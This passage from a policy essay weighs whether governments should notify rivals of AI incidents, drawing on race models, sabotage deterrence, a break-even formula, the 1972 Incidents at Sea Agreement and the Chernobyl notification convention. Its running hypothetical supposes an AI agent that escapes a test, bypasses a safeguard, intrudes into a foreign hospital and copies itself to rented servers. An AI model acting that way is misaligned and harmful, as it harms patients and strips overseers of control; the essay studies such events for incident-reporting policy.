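Neither model includes a state that chooses to disclose information, a limit that Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their own. The models show what might happen after information is revealed, but not whether a government would be wise to reveal it. They also deal with information about capability, which is only part of what a failure report reveals.

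The rival learns from the hospital intrusion that the sender's agents are skilled, which may narrow or widen the gap it had imagined. The intrusion also suggests that the sender takes less care than the rival thought. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, that is bad for safety, because a rival's victory is worth less to a state if it is likely to end in disaster. When s₂ falls in the formula above, state 1 therefore has less to lose by cutting its own safety to win. Assuming that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, they also find that a democracy takes less care when racing against an autocracy that cuts corners than when racing against another democracy.

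A failure can also show that the technology, including the rival's own, is more dangerous than anyone thought. In that case the effect may be the opposite. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose progress can outrun safety research, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety advances at speed g, expressed as a fraction of the firms' maximum development speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. A single number, λ, represents the danger of racing. If λ is less than (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that are level with each other will not keep to the pace of safety permanently. If λ is more than (1 − g)α, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium.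 Between these two values, either outcome is possible.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two values are 0.5 and 1. A failure that raised both firms' estimate of λ from 0.4 to 0.7 would therefore make restraint possible. News of capability can also help. At some intermediate levels of danger, the firms can sustain restraint only if they learn of each other's progress quickly, because a long delay lets one build a large lead in secret.

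*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists, models a race in which a firm that stops cannot start again. If the firms see each other stop and know each other to be rational, a greater danger lowers the furthest point that the race can reach. With the numbers from one of its examples, doubling the initial danger from 0.2 to 0.4 halves that limit. But if each firm strongly suspects that the other is the type that never stops, both race on until the disaster happens. A notice may therefore slow the rival down if it shows that the technology is dangerous, but speed it up if it suggests that the sender is reckless.

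The stated cause of a failure affects what a rival learns from the report. "An engineer left a connection open" is a reassuring explanation of the hospital intrusion, but the rival learns little about AI from it, because its own engineers may be more careful. "The agent bypassed a safeguard that we had tested and thought sound" might make the rival worry about its own agents. That explanation could do more to slow the race, though it also reveals a more impressive capability.

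*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of a disaster, however large, need not deter competitors, because leaders who think coming second would be infinitely bad will remove safeguards to go faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing also tends to promote secrecy. The governments with the most to learn from each other's failures may therefore be the least willing to report them.

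### Would an admission invite sabotage?

A rival might respond to a loss of control, in which operators can no longer direct or stop a system, by trying to end the whole programme. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang give two reasons for doing so. A state racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could lose control of it and endanger every other state, or keep control and perhaps dominate them. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to sabotage such a project in either case, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, perhaps with physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A notice about an agent that escaped from a test and broke into a hospital would give a nervous rival some evidence for both fears, since the agent was skilful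 and its makers had failed to contain it.

Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, objects that governments cannot reliably see how close a rival is to superintelligence, so they may miss a real attempt or attack a harmless project. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, share this doubt and also question whether sabotage would stop a determined state. If governments do see so little, an honest notice could correct a mistaken belief that would otherwise lead to a strike. It could equally give a government already inclined to strike its first clear sign of danger.

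How a rival reacts to a notice may depend on how soon it expects the sender to reach a decisive capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Bas and Coe's model of nuclear proliferation, in which a rival's estimate of how soon a weapon will be ready predicts preventive war better than the existence of a weapons programme does. By analogy, a notice is dangerous if it makes the rival think the sender is much closer to that capability. A report of a break-in through an open connection with a leaked password would probably change the rival's estimate very little, but a report that a system had escaped by designing an attack nobody understood might change it a great deal.

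A government also has to weigh the danger of sending a notice against the danger of saying nothing. If it says nothing and the rival finds the agent in the hospital anyway, the rival will learn both that the agent escaped and that the government hid the escape. An attack on a data centre also would not remove an agent that had already copied itself to rented servers elsewhere. To find the copies, the rival would need the company's logs and help from its engineers, which it would be unlikely to get after an attack.

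Fear of a preventive strike is therefore a weak reason to keep quiet about something like the hospital intrusion. It's a much better reason if the company has lost control of a system far more capable than any the rival has and has not recovered it, particularly if the rival has no other way to find out. But that is also when the rival most needs the warning. Fudenberg and Koh describe the proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors as an outline of how threats of sabotage might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Such threats could discourage recklessness, but if admitting a failure were enough to trigger them, governments would mainly learn to hide their failures.

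### A break-even rule

A simple calculation brings these considerations together. Let d be the chance that the rival detects the event without being told. If it does, it retaliates with probability r_s. After a notice it retaliates with probability r_n. Retaliation costs the sender L, and the notice itself has a revelation cost of K. Silence then costs d·r_s·L on average, and notifying costs r_n·L + K. The sender should notify if

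d·r_s·L − r_n·L > K,

or, solving for d, if

d > r_n/r_s + K/(r_s·L).

With invented values of L = 100, K = 5, r_s = 0.4 and r_n = 0.1, the threshold is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. Even if the notice revealed nothing of value, the threshold would still be 0.25, because a notice always draws the rival's attention to the event. If the rival probably would not have noticed the event, the sender takes on a risk of retaliation that it could have avoided. If the rival did not believe notices at all, r_n would equal r_s and notifying would never be worthwhile, so the features that make a notice hard to fake matter here too.

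The table applies the rule to the three classes of event and to a hospital intrusion that the sender could explain only by exposing an intelligence source. L stays at 100 and r_s at 0.4 throughout.

| Event | d | r_n | K | Cost of silence | Cost of notifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital intrusion | 0.95 | 0.1 | 5 | 38 | 15 |
| Blackout at home | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Contained near miss | 0.05 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
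| Hospital intrusion that exposes a source | 0.95 | 0.1 | 30 | 38 | 40 |

Notifying the rival leaves the sender clearly better off after the ordinary hospital intrusion and slightly better off after the blackout. It leaves the sender slightly worse off after the near miss (last row), even though the rival would never retaliate for an event that did it no harm. The sender loses slightly more by revealing information than it gains by reassuring the rival, so it would prefer to send a vaguer notice that protected the source, if the rival would still believe it.

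Fear of sabotage would add to the sender's expected loss from notifying. If admitting a failure raised the chance of a strike by one percentage point, and a strike would mean a loss of 1,000 for the sender, the average loss from notifying would rise by 10 and the threshold for d would rise from 0.375 to 0.625. The sender would then do better to stay silent about the blackout but still report the hospital intrusion. This result depends heavily on a small probability that no government can estimate well.

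The rule's terms affect one another, although it treats them as separate. K should include only what the rival's investigators would not have discovered anyway, so it tends to be smaller when d is high. A working practice of notification also changes r_s because it makes silence more suspicious, as in the Bayesian example.

The rule also leaves out the value of what the rival learns about safety. In the race models, a disaster harms both sides whoever causes it, so the sender benefits if its rival avoids the same mistake. For the near miss in the table, the sender would gain from giving notice if that lesson were worth more than 3 to it. But the sender might be able to pass on the lesson without describing the incident, and then this benefit would not be a reason to give notice.

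Reciprocity could make up the difference instead. Suppose a government loses 3 on balance by sending a near-miss notice and gains 4 by receiving one. Two governments that trade notices each gain 1 per exchange, but either would gain more by receiving notices and sending none. The exchange can last only if each expects the other to stop sending notices if it does. *The IAEA Solution* models a larger bargain of this type, in which the leader in a technology race shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Competitors can sometimes keep to such a pact without outside enforcement.

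This calculation includes only what the sender gains or loses. A prompt notice might let the hospital reopen several hours earlier, but that benefit is included only if the sender cares about the patients or expects some credit for helping them.

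## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and its record

Since 1972 the American and Soviet (later Russian) navies have had an agreement to tell each other about dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. They were still holding yearly talks about it in 2021, so there is nearly half a century of evidence about how such an exchange works between rivals. But reporting is a small part of the agreement, which consists mostly of rules about how captains and pilots should behave when they meet.

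### Collisions and mock attacks

The first clashes happened in the air. More than a hundred American and Soviet aviators died in air duels between 1945 and 1960, according to the historian David Winkler (quoted in Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2018). In the 1960s the Soviet Union built a fleet that could operate far from home, and confrontations between ships became common. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes crews on both sides playing chicken, bumping hulls, flying low over decks, aiming weapons and shining searchlights at ships' bridges at night.

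Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan while it was trying to keep them from disrupting flights off the aircraft carrier USS Hornet. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of another carrier, USS Essex, in the Norwegian Sea. It crashed while attempting one more, killing everyone on board. A mock attack looks like a real one until the aircraft turns away, so the officers on deck had very little time to decide whether to shoot.

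The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs finished the work in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. President Nixon's planned visit to Moscow gave them a deadline. The Soviet delegation wanted a fixed minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft, but Pedrozo writes that the Americans refused. The American navy secretary, John Warner, and the commander of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the agreement at the Moscow summit on 25 May 1972.

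### What the two navies agreed to do

Article II obliges commanders to follow the international collision regulations, the traffic rules of the sea. The U.S. Navy's instructions to its forces, *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), explain that these regulations did not fully cover ships that follow other ships to watch them, and that no internationally recognised rules existed for encounters between aircraft and ships.

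Articles III and IV fill these gaps. Under Article III, a ship near the other side's formation must not get in its way, and a ship on surveillance must stay far enough away to avoid a collision and must not embarrass or endanger the ship it is watching. Ships must stay clear of vessels that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. They may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on those ships' bridges. Article IV requires pilots to approach the other side's ships and aircraft with caution, and bans mock attacks, aerobatics over ships and dropping dangerous objects near them.

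Ships also have to signal what they are about to do. In 1974 the two navies adopted a table of extra signals for crews to send by flag, flashing light or radio. Examples quoted by the Federation of American Scientists include "UY2", which means that a ship is preparing for missile exercises, and "ZL3", which means that the sender has received a signal but not understood it. A captain who sees "UY2" knows why the ship ahead is moving its launchers. Unlike a notification, which is sent after something has gone wrong, the signal arrives before anyone has misread the movement.

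Article VI requires each side to broadcast a warning, normally three to five days ahead, of planned actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. This requirement would cover a missile exercise but not a missile fired by mistake.

Only one provision of the agreement covers reporting after an incident. Under it, the two navies exchange information through their naval attachés, the officers each country posts at its embassy in the other's capital. Delegations from both navies also meet annually to review the year's encounters.

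Under U.S. Navy instructions, a ship sends a short message soon after an encounter, giving positions, speeds and any signals exchanged, so that the head of the navy can raise it with the Russian attaché. A detailed report follows within 15 working days, with a chronology, a reconstruction on a chart and, ideally, narrated video. The Navy considers video by far the most convincing evidence of a violation and advises crews to keep part of their own ship in the foreground for scale. Commanders also have to report when the other side accuses them of breaking the rules.

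Most of this evidence concerns complaints, in which one navy usually tells the other what the other's ship did and asks it to stop. An AI notification would go in the opposite direction, from the side whose system caused the harm to the side that suffered it. The agreement allows for admissions, since it covers collisions regardless of fault, but its best-known successes all began with a protest from the victim.

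The first yearly review, in Washington in May 1973, produced a protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships. Each government also promised to tell its merchant ships about the agreement, although their crews did not have to do anything. The protocol is an early sign that the two governments could use the reviews to change the rules as well as to argue about breaches.

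### Did the number of incidents fall?

Two years after the agreement entered into force, incidents had fallen from a hundred a year to forty, according to Pedrozo, who cites a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, reports that incidents dropped substantially during the first decade but gives no numbers. In 1985 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said that their frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

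These figures are a weak basis for measuring the effect, partly because what counts as an incident varies a great deal. *Incidents at Sea*, Bogart's review of Winkler's later book, says the book lists some 250 adversarial encounters. A rate of a hundred a year would exceed that total in under three years, so the two tallies must be counting different things. The published counts are also American and depend on what crews choose to report. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), a message to the whole fleet, said that units were reporting too few of their incidents with Russian forces. It gave the example of a mock attack beyond visual range, which might never produce a report. Underreporting weakened the American position at the yearly talks, so commanders were to report an encounter whenever they were in doubt. Such an order could raise the number of recorded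 incidents even if Russian pilots flew no differently.

The fall in incidents could also have had other causes. The agreement was part of détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers in the early 1970s, and sailors under orders to be polite might have behaved better even without it. The two navies may simply have met less often. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, describes several benign years after 1972, followed by changes in American policy and strategy that brought the ships into closer contact. Stricter international collision regulations also came into force in 1977.

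American and Soviet forces behaved fairly well even when relations were bad, so détente cannot explain the whole record. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them and partly credits the agreement. Relations worsened again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, but Winkler's dissertation finds that, with small exceptions, naval and air forces continued to behave correctly.

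The effect of professional interest is harder to separate from that of the agreement. No captain wants to lose his ship, yet captains in both navies played chicken throughout the 1960s, because one who gave way first would have looked weak and could not count on the other side to do the same next time. The agreement gave captains on both sides the same orders. It probably worked because they already wanted to stop, so it might have done little for two navies that did not.

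The best evidence comes from individual complaints, because behaviour changed soon after them. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, west of Sakhalin Island. The Soviet navy then harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure, and Winkler quotes the American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Sylvester Foley, as saying that the Soviets then stopped. Lehman had described more routine complaints a few months earlier. When a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next yearly meeting and it ended. The Soviets in turn objected to how American fighters joined up with their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures.

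These accounts all come from American officers and officials, who had reason to present the agreement as a success. Even so, they are more convincing than the totals, because a general improvement in relations would not explain why a particular practice ended after a particular complaint, especially in the autumn of 1983.

Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is more sceptical. According to a summary of his talk in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, he thinks the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension. The two claims are compatible, because a navy can stop pointing its guns at a rival while still following it, building more submarines and preparing to fight it. The negotiators wanted to keep a reckless captain from starting a war, not to create a friendship, so Zhang's point is not a serious objection to the agreement.

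### How it survived the bad years

The agreement came close to breaking down in 1980. That April, the United States sent USS Harlan County to watch Soviet naval exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft in eight days, and two more before the end of the month. Winkler (2022) reports in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that Pentagon officials had already considered postponing the yearly review, due in Moscow on 12 May, or moving it to a neutral city, because Soviet troops were in Afghanistan. After the violations, the head of the US Navy considered postponing it too.

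M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued against canceling the review. He warned that the Soviets could claim that the United States had breached the agreement and that the two sides would have to renegotiate it. He also argued that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, so violations were a poor reason to cancel it. He prevailed, and two weeks later an American delegation was in Moscow discussing the Harlan County.

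After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans continued the talks but cut back on the socializing around them, which let their government show disapproval without losing the meeting. They declined lavish social events outside Moscow, annoying their hosts, who repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Visiting Soviet officers had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia.

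It helped that the talks were between naval officers. The U.S. Navy tells its officers that exchanges with the attaché are not diplomatic protests and should not be described as such. If a case calls for a protest, diplomats deliver it separately. An officer can therefore say that a destroyer came too close without accusing a government of aggression, and his counterpart can look into it without defending his country's honour. Winkler's dissertation concludes that this channel did more to change the behaviour of the two navies than conventional diplomacy did. By the 1980s it was the only direct contact between the two militaries, and the officers also used it to discuss other concerns.

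The two navies also handled their disputes mostly in private. This made it easier for either to change its procedures, because doing so after a public accusation would look like backing down. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called his 1985 article on the agreement *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*.

The Soviet navy had its own reason to protect the agreement. Captain Edward Melanson, who served in the American delegation, told Winkler that the Americans saw it as a technical agreement, whereas Soviet naval officers valued it because it set them apart from the rest of their armed forces as the only ones who dealt directly with their American counterparts. After the harassment off Sakhalin, Soviet officers were conciliatory at the 1984 review, and another delegate, Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, thought they did everything they could to save the agreement.

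Both sides were open to much the same complaints. Each followed the other's ships and had pilots who flew too low, so each arrived at the review with grievances and some awkward questions to answer. This made it easier to concede a point, because the other side would have to concede one soon.

Some of the trust was personal. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American delegation in 1973, told his team to be completely honest and to show no interest in secrets. An airline then lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel falsely replied, for reasons he never understood, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev believed him because the admission was embarrassing, and spent the rest of the visit telling people what an honest man Weinel was.

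### Gaps and failures

The agreement covers submarines only when they are on the surface. Smith attributes the absence of rules for encounters between submarines to American insistence. The two navies were least able to anticipate underwater encounters, but left them out because discussing them would have revealed too much. Submarines rely on concealment, and a report of an underwater near-collision would reveal that a submarine had been there, and perhaps how close it could get without being heard. In February 1992 the American submarine USS Baton Rouge, on a secret mission near a Russian naval base, collided with a Russian submarine, damaging both. Accounts differ on whether either crew knew the other was there.

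A different kind of failure occurred in the Black Sea on 12 February 1988, when two Soviet frigates rammed two American warships, USS Yorktown and USS Caron. The American ships were sailing through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea, to challenge a Soviet rule that foreign warships needed permission. Aceves quotes the Yorktown's message that a Soviet ship had "deliberately shouldered" her, causing minor damage to the hull and putting two missiles out of action.

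The Caron reported a violation of the 1972 agreement, but the agreement applies only outside territorial waters, and the ships were inside them because the governments disagreed about their rights there. Both sides knew what the other was doing and why, so no exchange of information would have prevented the collision. The governments settled the dispute through talks about the law, declaring jointly in September 1989 that warships may make an innocent passage through territorial waters without asking or giving notice. In the same year they signed a second agreement, on dangerous military activities, which covers situations such as accidental entry into the other's territory and interference with command networks.

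Since 2014 Russian pilots have repeatedly done what Article IV forbids. They buzzed the American destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Black Sea in April 2014 and again in the Baltic in April 2016. Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016) reported an American official's estimate that one jet in the second case came within 30 feet, close enough to leave a wake in the water. The two governments agreed that summer to uphold the 1972 agreement. These passes were deliberate, and a government that intends to frighten a crew already knows the effect of its actions.

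Russia still found the talks somewhat useful. Delegations met in Moscow in July 2018 and, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021), again in May 2021. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Winkler wrote that the war could justify withdrawing from such agreements, but that the 1972 negotiators had designed theirs for exactly this sort of tension.

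### Why the Chinese versions did less

Many countries copied the agreement. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* records that twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed one with the Soviet Union. In January 1998 the United States and China signed a weaker agreement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular talks about safety at sea but contained no rules of manoeuvre comparable to those of 1972.

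The 1998 agreement's first big test came on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea. The American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China held the crew for eleven days, until the American ambassador negotiated their release. Officials did not discuss the collision under the agreement until a special meeting in Guam that September, more than five months after it happened.

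In March 2009, five Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, USNS Impeccable, in the South China Sea. Two of them, both cargo ships, tried to snag the cable it was towing and then stopped in front of it, forcing it to make an emergency stop. The United States protested, and China rejected its account. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that the 1998 agreement had been inadequate and hoped that the dispute might lead to a version of the 1972 agreement.

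Pedrozo, a former navy lawyer who had worked in the Pentagon during the negotiations with China, thought that copying the Incidents at Sea Agreement with China would be a mistake. The Americans and Soviets both wanted their ships to be free to go almost anywhere. But China holds that foreign militaries may not gather intelligence in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, and the United States disagrees. American officials consider an encounter safe if the surveillance ship finishes its work undisturbed, while Chinese officials think the ship should not be there. Pedrozo expected China to use any negotiation to push the surveillance flights and ships away, much as the Soviets had sought a fixed distance in 1971.

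Pedrozo also objected that the wrong parties would be signing. After 2001 the Chinese navy and air force behaved more professionally, but fisheries patrols, ocean surveyors, trawlers and cargo ships took over the harassment, and an agreement between navies would not have bound them. Incident counts can mislead for the same reason, since a tally of encounters between the two navies would have shown an improvement while American crews were fending off fishing boats with a water hose. Pedrozo's argument that the Chinese navy was too weak for the Americans to treat as an equal is less convincing now that that navy has grown.

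In November 2014 the Chinese and US defence ministries signed two memoranda, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air. Earlier that year both countries had joined some twenty others in a code for unplanned encounters at sea. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* describes these understandings as ambiguous and voluntary, and argues that they leave the dispute about the law of the sea unresolved. One of the memoranda provides for a yearly assessment of incidents under the 1998 agreement, so on paper the US-Chinese arrangements now have most of the parts of the US-Soviet agreement.

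Bob Jones, a naval officer, proposed that the United States and China give their 1998 agreement more authority by signing it again at executive level, on the model of the 1972 agreement (Jones 2019). That might make it harder for either side to ignore, but it would not bring the fishing fleet under naval command or settle what foreign ships may do near the Chinese coast. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on most of the substance before they wrote down the procedure. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, still take the 1998 agreement as a precedent for AI because it shows that the United States and China can keep a narrow, regular meeting going.

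### How far the analogy holds for AI

Both navies usually saw the same event. When a bomber flew low over a destroyer, its pilot and the ship's crew knew within seconds what had happened, and the two sides later argued about distances and blame. This is close to the favourable case in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, where both states can observe the mistake. After an AI agent's intrusion into a foreign hospital, each side has only part of the evidence. The naval record therefore provides little evidence about whether a government will believe an explanation it cannot check against what its own people saw.

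Sailors could also tell whom to complain about. A warship flies a flag and carries a hull number, and her captain answers to an admiral who can order him to stop. An AI agent running on rented servers has no flag, and the company that built it is not part of a chain of command. The Chinese trawlers are a better comparison, because the United States first had to show that the Chinese government was behind them. A notice of an AI accident would have to provide the identification that a hull number provides at sea. Even a government that knows which company is responsible can't necessarily stop the agent. Foley could tell the Soviets to cut it out in 1983 because Soviet commanders controlled their ships, but after a loss of control nobody could carry out such a request.

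The third condition, that a report should give little away, holds for some AI incidents. A destroyer's manoeuvres were visible to anyone nearby, and the U.S. Navy does not normally classify the details of an encounter. A notice about an agent that used a leaked password and an open connection would reveal almost as little. A notice about an agent that had found a new way into well-defended networks would reveal more, as a report from a submarine would. If governments follow the example of 1972, they'll agree to discuss incidents of the first kind and leave out the second, however dangerous.

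Another difference is that most of the encounters at sea in the 1960s were deliberate, and the two navies reduced them by ordering captains to behave differently. A ban on AI accidents would achieve nothing, because nobody causes them on purpose, but governments could agree on rules for how companies test AI agents. They could agree that companies will not run hacking tests on machines connected to the internet, or that test agents will carry a mark that a foreign defender can recognise, as a ship signals that it is preparing for missile exercises. Most of the 1972 agreement consists of rules of conduct like these, and they would prevent some incidents that governments could otherwise only explain in a notice afterwards. The mark would be the weaker rule, because an intelligence service could put it on a real attack, whereas a captain who signals an exercise and then opens fire fools his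 rival for only a few seconds.

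## Chernobyl and the 1986 convention on early notification

The 1972 agreement mostly relies on the injured navy to complain. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident instead requires the state where the accident happened to report it. That state usually knows first and has the most to hide. Governments wrote the convention in the summer of 1986, after the Soviet Union had waited almost three days to admit that a reactor at Chernobyl had exploded.

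### From the explosion to the first statement

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, during a planned shutdown (BTA, *Chernobyl Nuclear Disaster Reaches 40-Year Mark*, 2026). The station's managers at first told Moscow that the reactor was intact, partly because their instruments could not register the highest radiation levels. An AI company could cause a similar delay by assuring its government that a test was under control. A government commission reached the site that evening, and on the afternoon of 27 April buses evacuated the nearly 50,000 residents of Pripyat, the town next to the station. By then Soviet leaders knew the accident was serious but had told no other country.

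On the morning of Monday 28 April, Cliff Robinson, a chemist at the Forsmark nuclear power station north of Stockholm, set off an alarm when he walked past a radiation monitor. His shoes were contaminated with material from some 1,100 kilometres away, according to Energia.gr's *How Sweden alerted the world about the danger of the Chernobyl disaster*. He later recalled thinking that a war had started and someone had set off a nuclear bomb. His managers suspected their own reactors. They raised the alert after about an hour and sent some 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away, according to Kyiv Post's *The discovery*. (A Radio Liberty broadcast from the time, quoted in RFE/RL's *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark*, gave the number as 600.) High readings then came in from elsewhere in Sweden and from Finland, and weather data showed that the wind had carried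 the material from the east.

Sweden could work this out quickly because its military had spent years watching for nuclear weapons tests. The IAEA's *Nuclear plant safety* attributes the early mapping of the fallout to the Swedish defence research institute's air-sampling stations and detection laboratory. The mixture of radioactive substances on the stations' filters matched a release from a damaged reactor and ruled out a bomb.

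When the Scandinavian governments asked Moscow for an explanation, Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened, Time reported. At 9 p.m., almost 68 hours after the explosion, a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement. Christensen (1986), in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, called the acknowledgement unprecedented. The statement gave no date for the accident, no estimate of how much radioactivity had escaped and no forecast of where it would go.

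### What the silence cost Moscow

The delay made it hard for the Soviet government to reassure anyone, even when it was telling the truth. Two people had died at the station on the first night, but some Western news reports put the dead in the thousands. The Soviet news agency Tass complained of "unfounded exaggeration", in a statement quoted in Ukrinform's *Chornobyl*. Tass was right about the number at that point, but foreigners had little reason to believe it. Radio Moscow made matters worse by calling the damage to the reactor "insignificant", as The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets* reported in May. Los Angeles Times' *Radiation Falls, Reactor Cooler, Soviets Declare* describes how state media went from near silence to cheerful reports and attacks on the Western press. Cassidy's *Chernobyl at 40* (2026) uses the files of the Stasi, the East German secret police, to show the extent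 of the Soviet misinformation campaign.

On 5 May the leaders of the seven largest Western economies, meeting in Tokyo, publicly rebuked the Soviet Union for failing to inform other countries. The European Community suspended imports of fresh food from the Soviet Union and several of its neighbours. Poland, a Soviet ally, also received no warning and had to rely on its own monitoring stations. On 29 April it began giving iodine to millions of children to protect them from thyroid cancer. Iodine works best before exposure or within a few hours of it, so a Soviet warning on 26 April, the day of the accident, would have made the treatment much more effective.

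The Soviet government changed course within weeks. In a television address on 14 May, Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international system for prompt warning of nuclear accidents. In August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a long account of the disaster, and its candour surprised many of them. But the scientists put most of the blame on the operators and played down a flaw in the control rods that was still present in more than a dozen other Soviet reactors.

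### What the convention requires

The IAEA had already worked out guidelines in 1983 and 1984 on which events states should report and what information they should exchange when a release crosses a border. The guidelines were voluntary, and the Soviet Union did not follow them. Between 21 July and 15 August 1986, experts from 62 countries wrote a binding agreement to replace the guidelines, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted the convention on 26 September. Flakus and Johnson remark in *Binding Agreements for Nuclear Safety* (1998) on how soon after the accident this happened. The convention entered into force on 27 October (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). States are still joining, and Verdragenbank's *Convention on Early Notification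 of a Nuclear Accident* lists Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan as new parties in 2025.

Article 1 requires a state to notify others if an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). The duty extends to accidents at private companies under the state's jurisdiction. It covers reactors "wherever located", fuel plants, waste stores, transport, medical and industrial isotopes, and isotope power sources in spacecraft. The lawyer Berthold Moser, in a commentary reprinted by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), points out that the duty applies even before any damage has occurred, if harm is probable.

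Italy wanted states to report every accident with a significant release, whether or not it crossed a border. The Italian expert objected that Article 1 let the state where the accident happened judge whether other states would be affected. He argued that the duty to warn should hold until it was clear that no other state would be affected. Italy signed the convention anyway, with a declaration that Article 1 was unsatisfactory.

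His objection also applies to AI. A trigger like the one in Article 1 would not cover a blackout confined to the home country, however much it alarmed the rival state. In the first hours after an AI agent escapes, a government may not know which countries the agent has reached.

Under Article 2, the state must "forthwith" tell the affected states and the IAEA that an accident has happened, giving its nature, time and place, and then "promptly" send further details. Governments can therefore send the first message before they understand the accident. Article 5 makes this easier because it requires only data "then available", including an "assumed" cause, and provides for updates. The table compares the Article 5 list with what a notice about the hospital intrusion might contain.

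| Information under Article 5 | Counterpart for the hospital intrusion |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | Time of the intrusion and addresses of the servers |
| Facility or activity involved | The company and the test it was running |
| Assumed or established cause, and likely development | The open connection, and whether the agent is still active |
| Type, form and quantity of the material released | The agent's tools, stolen passwords and any copies of itself |
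| Weather and water conditions | Other networks the agent could reach |
| Results of environmental monitoring | The company's logs |
| Protective measures taken or planned | Servers shut down and passwords cancelled |
| Predicted behaviour of the release over time | What the agent is likely to do next |

A state can provide most of the nuclear list without revealing much that would help a rival. The height of a plume, for example, may help a neighbour decide whether to keep children indoors, but an enemy gains little from it. The fourth row would reveal much more for AI than for a reactor, because a list of an agent's tools would show the rival what the agent can do. The last row would also be harder to fill in for AI. Meteorologists can forecast where a cloud will go, but engineers who have lost control of an agent may have little idea what it will try next.

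### The agency as intermediary

Article 7 requires each party to name an authority and a contact point, and the IAEA keeps the list. These contact points and the IAEA's own must be available at all hours. Under Article 4, the IAEA forwards a notice to all parties to the convention, its own member states and any other state that may be affected. A government can therefore warn all of them with one message, including countries with which it has no diplomatic relations. The IAEA also runs regular exercises, the simplest of which check whether the contact points answer.

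Under the convention, the agency mainly relays messages, unlike the confidential intermediaries that can examine secret evidence for wary governments. It has no power to send inspectors to an accident or to declare that one has happened. Article 5 lets a state send details in confidence, and Article 6 requires that state to answer questions from affected states as far as is reasonably practicable.

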